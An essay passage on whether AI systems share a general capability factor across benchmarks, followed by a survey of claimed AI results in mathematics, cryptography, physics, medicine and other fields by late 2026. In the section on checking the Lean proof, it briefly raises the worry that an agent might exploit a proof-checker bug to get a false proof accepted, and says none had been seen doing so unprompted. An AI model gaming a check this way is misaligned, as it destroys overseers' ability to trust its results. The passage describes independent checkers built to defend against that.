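The share of variance that the first component explains therefore depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they correlate. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.4 give 45%, compared with 60% for three. Krakauer reports that the share in people is typically 40 to 60%.

### Models as test-takers

Krakauer treated language models as the test-takers, collecting published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores on these five benchmarks.

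Using only five tests explains some of the difference from the human figure, but most of it is real. A share of 90% on five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.88, whereas 50% on twelve tests would imply about 0.45.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern using rank correlations, which depend only on how two benchmarks order the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a programming test as to its rank on another mathematics test. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

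Krakauer also repeated the analysis within each of four periods to see whether the general factor was weakening. Krakauer left out the science benchmark this time so that more models could be included.

| Models released | Number of models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
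| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins when step-by-step reasoning models arrived. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that AI companies stopped sharing one approach and began to specialise.

The 64% comes from only four models, too few to support that conclusion. To see what chance would produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from April to September 2024, which removes any real correlation between tests. One in twenty shuffles still gave a first component of 64% or more. With four models, chance would produce such a figure even more often. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too little data for a significance test.

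The earlier decline has somewhat better support. With the science benchmark included, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, each with seven models. Specialisation could explain this, but so could ceiling effects. By 2024 the best models answered most questions correctly on several of these benchmarks, and as the real differences between models shrink, random variation makes up more of the remaining differences in their scores. When Krakauer instead pooled all the models with scores on the four benchmarks, the first component still explained 93% of the variance.

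Krakauer then removed the first component from the five benchmark scores. Seven of the ten pairs now correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. He concluded that models gain in one skill by losing in another. But removing the component would produce almost the same average even without such a tradeoff. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average score. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on another, which forces the average correlation among five tests to about −0.25.

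Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53). There may be smaller factors beneath the general one, for difficult reasoning and for routine procedures.

### A second dimension, and scores by subject

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests, including questions about videos, office work on a computer and a factory-building game. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. This share is lower than Krakauer's partly because Epoch used more benchmarks. Many scores were missing too, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models.

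The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, but it was easy to interpret. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, and low if they were good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, so this "Claudiness" probably reflects the company's priorities.

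Subject-level versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index show the same kind of difference in newer models. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's ability using only the benchmarks in one subject. A mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170.

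Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports the following scores:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software would noticeably affect its test scores. Assuming a slope of 0.1 for illustration, we would expect Astra to score 50% on a mathematics test with a difficulty of 170 and 35% on an equally difficult software test.

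The gap is small, though, compared with the differences between older and newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is 36 points below Astra on the general index. In a sample of both old and new models, most of the variation will be between generations, so the analysis will find a strong general factor even if every model has clear strengths and weaknesses.

Differences of two or three points also need caution, because the estimates change. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.1 a general score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, two points higher than Lee's. A subject score may be based on as few as two benchmarks.

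A company can also change which subjects its models are relatively good at. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models have scored above their general level in software for most generations. They used to fall clearly short of that level in mathematics, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of it. These scores can't show whether mathematics or software has improved faster over the years, because Epoch rescales each subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

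### Whether one cause lies behind the correlation

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes unrelated work to improve, but developers do all of that work because customers want every ability.

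A contingent world could produce a strong general factor. Suppose a company has separate teams for mathematics, law and programming, and no team's work helps the others. If all three teams improve their part of the model every year, each new model will beat the previous one in all three subjects. The scores will correlate almost perfectly across models, even though closing the law team would not affect mathematics or programming.

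Godfrey Thomson raised a similar objection to Spearman in 1916. He showed that a general factor can arise when different tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If people have 100 independent skills and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random, any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Every correlation will be positive and the first component will be large, even though no general ability is involved.

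Release dates account for a considerable part of the correlation across models. On Krakauer's five benchmarks, the date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores. When Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models that are good for their age at one thing therefore tend to be good for their age at others, which the simplest version of the contingent story would not predict. But this could be because richer companies can afford to improve everything at once.

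Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, including logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and questions about sports. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the performance predicted by each model's size. He concludes that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for size.

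This finding could support either world. Size is not an ability, so a factor that tracks it is not evidence of general intelligence in Spearman's sense. But if enlarging a model improves its performance on logic, sarcasm and sports questions alike, size is a common cause that developers can use to improve all three. Kearns's correction also does not remove other shared causes, such as training data. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may share strengths and gaps.

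The choice of benchmarks limits all of these results. Most benchmarks consist of self-contained problems whose answers a program can mark. Some include multiple-choice questions on law and medicine, but answering those is very different from winning a case or treating a patient. The correlations can't show whether skill at diplomacy, teaching or running a laboratory rises with the rest, because those skills are barely in the data.

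Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have practised, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model. A more direct test would be to train a model on only one subject and measure how its performance in other subjects changes.

The evidence so far seems to point to something between the two worlds. The 77% that remains after removing the time trend suggests that abilities share causes other than the passage of time, while Claude's profile suggests that focused investment still matters. Epoch takes that profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, where progress could still be broad but would continue only as long as companies kept paying for each improvement. Disciplines with little money or training data would be left out, whereas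 in a deep world they would improve anyway.

### A strong general factor and an uneven profile

Even a perfect general factor among models would be compatible with enormous gaps between their abilities and people's. The invented scores below show why.

| | Chemistry questions | Appliance repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 |
| Model C | 80 | 30 |
| Human experts | 50 | 90 |

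The models' scores in the two fields correlate at exactly 1, and the first component explains all of the variance. Yet model C is 30 points above the experts in chemistry and 60 points below them in repair. A correlation depends only on how the models differ from one another, so adding 50 points to every model's repair score would leave it unchanged. The first step of principal component analysis subtracts each test's average, which removes any information about whether the models are good or bad at the test by human standards.

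With this pattern, models would improve in both fields together but overtake people at very different times. Model B has already passed the experts in chemistry. If each new generation added another 10 points in repair, models would need six more generations after model C to match people in that field.

Real data have this feature too, which is why Epoch's single scale didn't fit both people and models. The subject scores don't measure such gaps, because they reflect how hard tasks are for AI systems on average. Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software therefore don't mean it is further ahead of human mathematicians than of human programmers. It could even be ahead of one group and behind the other.

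### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that no single scale of intelligence could rank people and machines. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. There are a vast number of goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to list them or decide how much each should count.

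The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose an AI system scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in negotiation, while a person scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the system leads by 67.5 to 65. If negotiation counts twice as much as mathematics, the person leads by about 67 to 58. Counting algebra and geometry as separate subjects would favour the system again. Weights matter less when models are compared with one another, because their scores correlate so closely that most reasonable weightings put them in nearly the same order. This is why the Epoch index works as well as it does.

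Chilson and Schwitzgebel call humanlike patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Their examples include image recognition, where researchers can make a program mislabel a photograph it would normally get right by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Experiments have shown that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, which counts against critics who have taken these errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. People make strange errors too. Optical illusions fool almost everyone, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

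They therefore warn against inferring from a single bizarre failure that a system lacks broad ability, or from a high IQ test score that it has such ability. IQ tests may be a useful guide in people because the skills they measure go along with other skills, but those skills may not go together in a machine.

They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. This doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. A different design is a good reason to expect a machine's abilities to be uneven, but even its weakest ability could be above the human level.

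Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject generality as a goal. The group, which includes AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that even people aren't general. Humans evolved to do the tasks that mattered for survival, and they don't notice how bad they are at others. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

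Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite mind could do well in every computable environment, but they say the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because the first is about what a brain could learn without limits and the second is about what people can learn in a lifetime.

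Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They propose measuring how fast it learns new skills, so a system that can't yet practise tax law but could master it in a day would score higher than one that already knows it but learns slowly. This avoids testing an endless list of skills. But learning speed also varies between tasks, and combining the speeds into one number again requires weights. The proposal also leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

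Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to beat generalists, and conclude that the AI used to fold proteins shouldn't also be used to fold laundry. They cite evidence that training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, and the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best on every problem. However, the theorem concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. The disciplines people practise share a great deal, including language, logic and arithmetic, so one method could be the best available for all of them.

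It also matters whether a general system is compared with specialised systems or with people. It might predict protein structures less accurately than AlphaFold and still do it far better than any biologist. It could also run AlphaFold as a tool. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves favour combining specialists into larger systems, and such a combination could exceed people in every field even if no single part did.

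### Superiority without a single scale

The objections to a single scale don't rule out general superiority, because a system can exceed humans on every dimension even if nobody can combine the dimensions into one number. Suppose the system that scored 95 in mathematics improves from 40 to 75 in negotiation. It is now ahead of the person, who scored 60 and 70, in both subjects. Any positive weights will put it ahead overall, so the dispute about weights no longer affects the result. In general, if aᵢ is the system's ability in field i, hᵢ is the best human's and aᵢ > hᵢ in every field, then

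Σ wᵢaᵢ > Σ wᵢhᵢ

for all positive weights wᵢ. The fields don't need a common unit either. A system could make fewer diagnostic errors than the best doctors and prove theorems that the best mathematicians cannot, without anyone deciding how many errors equal one theorem.

Such a system might still be strange, because its lead in this example is 35 points in mathematics and 5 in negotiation, and it might make mistakes that no person would. Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence judges each cognitive domain separately, so it does not need a single scale.

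This approach does need an agreed list of fields, and the result depends on how finely the list divides them. Suppose a system has a 99.9% chance of leading in any given field, independently of the others. It would have a 98% chance of leading in every field on a list of 20 broad disciplines, but under a 14% chance on a list of 2,000 narrow specialities, where people would keep the lead in two on average. That is a good reason to require superiority in "virtually every" discipline rather than in all of them.

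## What AI has achieved in each field by late 2026

By December 2026, AI systems had solved problems in mathematics, computer science, cryptography and history that specialists had failed to solve for years. They still fell short of good employees at much ordinary office work. How much a result counts towards general superiority depends on which people the system beat, by what margin, how much human help it had, how the answer was checked, and how often the system succeeds. A record result shows that one system succeeded at least once, and that system is often an unreleased model working with an expert. Someone who buys a model to do a job needs to know how likely it is to succeed on the next task.

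### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part of the input is between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the centre line of the strip, where the real part is 1/2.

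If no zero has a real part above θ, the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^θ, ignoring slowly growing factors. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. If Riemann was right, the estimate of that count is off by at most about 10¹².

Until autumn 2026, mathematicians had ruled out zeros of the zeta function only in thin regions along the edges of the critical strip, which get thinner higher up. In October OpenAI published a 199-page proof by an internal model that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). It also reduced the possible error in estimating the number of primes below 10²⁴ to about 10²¹. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full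 Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

The proof adapts an argument from an easier setting. Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems in the twentieth century, and Sergei Stepanov later found a comparatively simple way to do it. To limit the number N of solutions, Stepanov built an auxiliary function that is zero at every solution. He also made each zero count many times over, by making the function's first few derivatives vanish there as well. If each zero has multiplicity m and the function has degree d, then

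mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

because a function of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity. The higher the multiplicity for a given degree, the tighter the limit on the number of solutions.

This method is hard to apply to whole numbers because there is no obvious way to differentiate them. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round the problem. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he directed the work towards the corresponding case for the primes. Claude then proposed replacing multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted sum over the primes up to X, the chain had √X links. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

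Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but he chose the starting point and the direction. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that the proof required extensive human guidance and that current AI couldn't have found it alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim. The second is harder to establish because nobody has reported a model attempting the same problem unaided, so for now the proof is evidence only of what a gifted mathematician and a model can do together.

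The comparison is with every mathematician who worked on the problem in 167 years, but the margin may be smaller than that suggests. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI and shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says the manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems. If Masullo can fix them, one person working without AI will have reached the same result not long afterwards.

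### How people checked a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines in the formal language Lean. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Volunteers checked it within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
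2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained identical copies of the proof.
3. Two independent programs compared the theorem that Alpöge proved with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled and that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers worked on an exported copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

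Two of the checkers each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is sound. Joachim Breitner had built one of them, con-leche, only months earlier. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year. Some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner hadn't seen any agent try this without being asked, but AI was now writing proofs far too long for a person to catch the trick by reading them.

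These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians value proofs largely for ideas they can reuse on other problems. They will probably extract some from this one, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously, but good human mathematicians still explain their work far better.

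### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

Two weeks after the Riemann proof, an internal OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture in topology, the study of shapes. In topology, two spaces match continuously if you can turn one into the other by stretching and bending, without tearing or gluing. They match smoothly if you can also do it without creasing, so that calculus works the same way on both. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that every smooth space that continuously matches the four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere.

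The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was the last question in its family to remain open. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) recounts that Stephen Smale settled the case of five and more dimensions in 1961, Michael Freedman settled the continuous version in four dimensions in 1982, and Grigori Perelman settled the three-dimensional case in 2002–2003. The mathematicians with whom AI is compared here therefore include some of the best topologists of the past sixty years, several of whom won the Fields Medal for closely related work.

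OpenAI's six papers, dated 4 December, construct exotic spheres and give two different proofs that they are exotic. Each proof relies on an invariant, a quantity that is equal for any two spaces that match smoothly, so a space whose invariant differs from the ordinary sphere's can't match it. One proof computes its invariant with monopoles, which topologists borrowed from physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", which record the ways of placing surfaces inside a four-dimensional space with small balls cut out of it. Where a surface meets the edge of a ball, it leaves a tangle of loops, and Khovanov homology, a theory of knots, supplies a label for each tangle.

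The lasagna proof relies heavily on earlier human work. Kim Morrison defined lasagna modules with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, and in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognises that the proof follows a programme Morrison had helped develop. The model carried out a plan that specialists already had but had been unable to finish. It did better than they had on the hardest part of the problem, but this is a smaller achievement than inventing the approach.

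Lean has accepted the monopole proof, which establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists and so settles the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers also argue for more, including that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. The lasagna proof had no Lean version when the papers appeared. Morrison set up a public plan for formalizing it and invited readers to use their AIs to work on the gaps.

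### How many open problems AI can solve

A famous result might be unrepresentative because the problem happens to suit AI. Yudkowsky argues, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, that this worry doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, since people named it as a test of advanced AI long before any model could attempt it. Naming it in advance does rule out picking the problem after the fact, but it is still only one problem, and coverage depends on how many others a model can solve.

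OpenAI's October release of 722 AI-generated math papers gives a better idea of the success rate. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the results, which came from an internal OpenAI model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The papers cover 372 of them. Leech and colleagues report that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted.

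A 6% success rate is extraordinary because specialists had left all of these problems open, though the model failed to completely solve about 94% of them. The release apparently includes proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to an AI-made ranking. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal.

In one of the major results, OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, such as x = 3, y = 5 for the equation y² = x³ − 2, but the question for fractions was open. The usual strategy was to look for a certain kind of formula that describes the whole numbers inside the fractions, which would extend the 1970 result to fractions, but nobody could find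 one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't use such a formula. It depends on two other new results from the same release.

Only 21% of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching through many candidates. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement by argument. People helped very little with most of the results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI got most of them by giving a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI produced the 7/8 result on the zeta function by some other procedure, probably with much more computing.

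Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which isn't unusual for research mathematics. Human specialists have to check the results without Lean proofs, and the release gave them hundreds of long papers at once.

The model behind the release wasn't on sale, so a mathematician with a subscription couldn't expect the same success rate. OpenAI also used a model that wasn't on sale to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium problems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI fully formalized its solution in Lean, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival solution that built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

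In mathematics, AI clearly leads in proving some statements that people have already formulated. These results don't show how AI compares with the best mathematicians at deciding which questions are worth asking, or at building a theory that others will use for decades.

### Theoretical computer science and cryptography

In early November a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of its run. The conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read to answer a yes-or-no question. Quantum computers need exponentially fewer reads than classical ones on some specially structured inputs. The theorem rules out such an advantage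 on most random inputs.

The reasoning has three steps. First, if a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial p in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. Second, the conjecture says that if p varies substantially from one input to another, at least one bit must have a large influence, meaning that flipping it changes p noticeably on average. In symbols, some bit has an influence of at least

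(V/d)^c

where V is the variance of p, d its degree and c a constant. Third, an ordinary computer can exploit this by reading the most influential bit, working out the polynomial that remains, and repeating. After a moderate number of reads the polynomial is nearly constant for most inputs, so the computer knows the quantum computer's likely answer without reading the rest.

The second step had resisted proof for years. Lean has certified the new proof, and Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood it. This makes it a more complete success than the Riemann proof by the field's usual standards. AI settled another central question in October, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That refutation also has a Lean proof.

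Cryptographers judge a scheme largely by how long it survives attack. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious flaw. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

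Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of operations needed to break it from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, which should make an attack about 18 billion billion times faster. HAWK's designers, who were best placed to find a mistake in the attack, evidently accepted it, because they withdrew the scheme the next day.

Comparing 60 hours with two years overstates the AI's advantage, because the reviewers had other work and other candidates to examine. But they were specialists with every reason to look for this kind of weakness, and they missed it. The attack doesn't show that AI is better than people at designing secure schemes, and it takes years of failed attacks to confirm that a scheme is secure.

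### Physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available model, on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

The comparison with experts is indirect, because no group of physicists took the same test. The reference answers came from physicists' work, and several of Astra's answers that graders first marked wrong turned out to be right because the human solutions contained errors. Astra was therefore at least close to the experts who wrote the problems in accuracy, and it cost far less. With only 50 problems, its true success rate on similar ones could be from about 89% to nearly 100%, so the test can't distinguish an expert who makes one mistake in fifty from one who makes one in ten.

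Somebody had also chosen calculations with definite answers. Physicists spend much of their time finding such questions or building equipment to test the answers. We can infer little from an excellent score about whether a model could have proposed the theory of relativity or designed a particle detector.

### Medicine and biology

The best evidence in medicine comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI program rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk.

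| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers missed per 1,000 | 195 | 262 |

Screening with AI missed about a quarter fewer cancers and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In an earlier analysis of the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

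This evidence is unusually solid because it eventually becomes clear who had cancer. However, the trial tested people and software working together, not the program alone. It also didn't compare the program with the best radiologists, and it covered only one kind of scan. Diagnosing a confused patient, deciding on a treatment and persuading the patient to follow it are separate skills, and each would need its own trial to compare AI with top doctors as reliably.

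In biology, AlphaFold remains the clearest case of superhuman performance. Some newer claims are harder to judge. For example, about 950 Claude agents are said to have discovered an enzyme system in September, but a research team in Copenhagen appears to have made essentially the same finding.

### Historical ciphers

Archives hold thousands of coded letters whose keys are lost. In autumn 2026, people with no special equipment began to read them using general-purpose AI models. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that users solved dozens. The engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had solved most of them since mid-September.

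Decipherments are easy to check. A wrong key turns a long coded letter into gibberish, so a key that produces coherent French with the right names and dates is almost certainly correct. AI is being compared with the historians and hobbyists who had tried the same ciphers, sometimes for many years. Other ciphers may have stayed unsolved mainly because few people had tried them, so AI's margin over a determined team of professional codebreakers is unknown.

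People still chose the documents and ran the models, but anyone could use these models, so the decipherments are better evidence of everyday ability than most of the mathematical results. Deciphering is a small part of history as a discipline. Historians still have to decide how far to believe a decoded letter and how it changes the account of the war.

### Software and office work

Williams raises the possibility that AI will be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Results from paid work in late 2026 somewhat fit this pattern.

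METR estimates that AI agents can finish programming tasks that take a skilled person days. But a program can pass its tests and still be badly written. The coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to measure whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. In Anthropic's own comparison, published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Colleagues would expect an experienced programmer to get more than half of their changes accepted, but the benchmark doesn't report how often top programmers meet its standard, so the score doesn't show how far behind them the model is.

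On GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the best model scored only 12% at launch. In Epoch AI's November test on its own research tasks, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, even though Claude Fable 5.2 earned an average of 82% of the marks. If a report is 82% right, someone may still have to find the other 18%, which can take as long as writing the report.

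In Epoch's research tasks, the models consistently reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder for a model to improve a draft by criticising it. Two Claude models did better at the more routine job of analysing a data centre, where they matched a paid contractor.

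Epoch's standard is demanding but well below the level of the world's best researchers. The models fell short of it, which is strong evidence against any claim that released models were generally superior in November 2026. However, the test is small and comes from a single organisation, and models may do better at employers whose tasks are more routine or whose staff have learned how to instruct them.

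### Unfamiliar puzzles

Models might do well in established fields because their training covered so much of the human work in them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to remove this advantage. Its small interactive games have no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%.

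By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. Astra scored 100% with a setup that suited OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified. Changing the surrounding software therefore raised Astra's score by about 30 points.

By these figures, AI went from far below the level of ordinary people to near it in eight months. The benchmark can't measure whether a model is better than people at the games, because its top score represents human-level play. The comparison group also consisted of people who could solve moderately difficult puzzles, and nobody has identified the world's best players of games that are new to everyone.

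### Law, social science, philosophy and the arts

In these fields, comparisons of AI with people are older, cover small parts of the work, or use a weak comparison group. Results from 2023 to 2025 tend to understate what current models can do, so they are more useful for showing what a good comparison would require than for measuring current ability.

OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed the American bar exam with a score around the top 10% of candidates. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this figure came from comparing GPT-4 with a group that included many people who had failed before. Against first-time candidates, GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile. Against those who passed, who were only beginning their careers as lawyers, it scored at about the 48th percentile overall and only about the 15th on the essays.

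The *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025) compared legal AI products with working lawyers on seven tasks. At least one product beat the lawyers on four of them, including summarising documents and answering questions about them. The lawyers did better at revising contracts and searching company filings. None of the tasks resembles arguing before a hostile judge or advising a client who hasn't disclosed everything.

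In social science, models are good at predicting how people respond to messages. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the effects measured in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were as accurate as those of human forecasters or more so. In a 2026 study, AI was also more persuasive than debate champions. Prediction and persuasion are useful skills for a social scientist, but someone who excelled at them could still be poor at designing a study or explaining why a society changed.

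There is even less evidence of what AI has achieved in philosophy. Models did worse than people on METR's test of scoring philosophical arguments, but the test treats other people's judgments as the correct answers, so a model would lose marks for spotting a flaw that everyone else missed.

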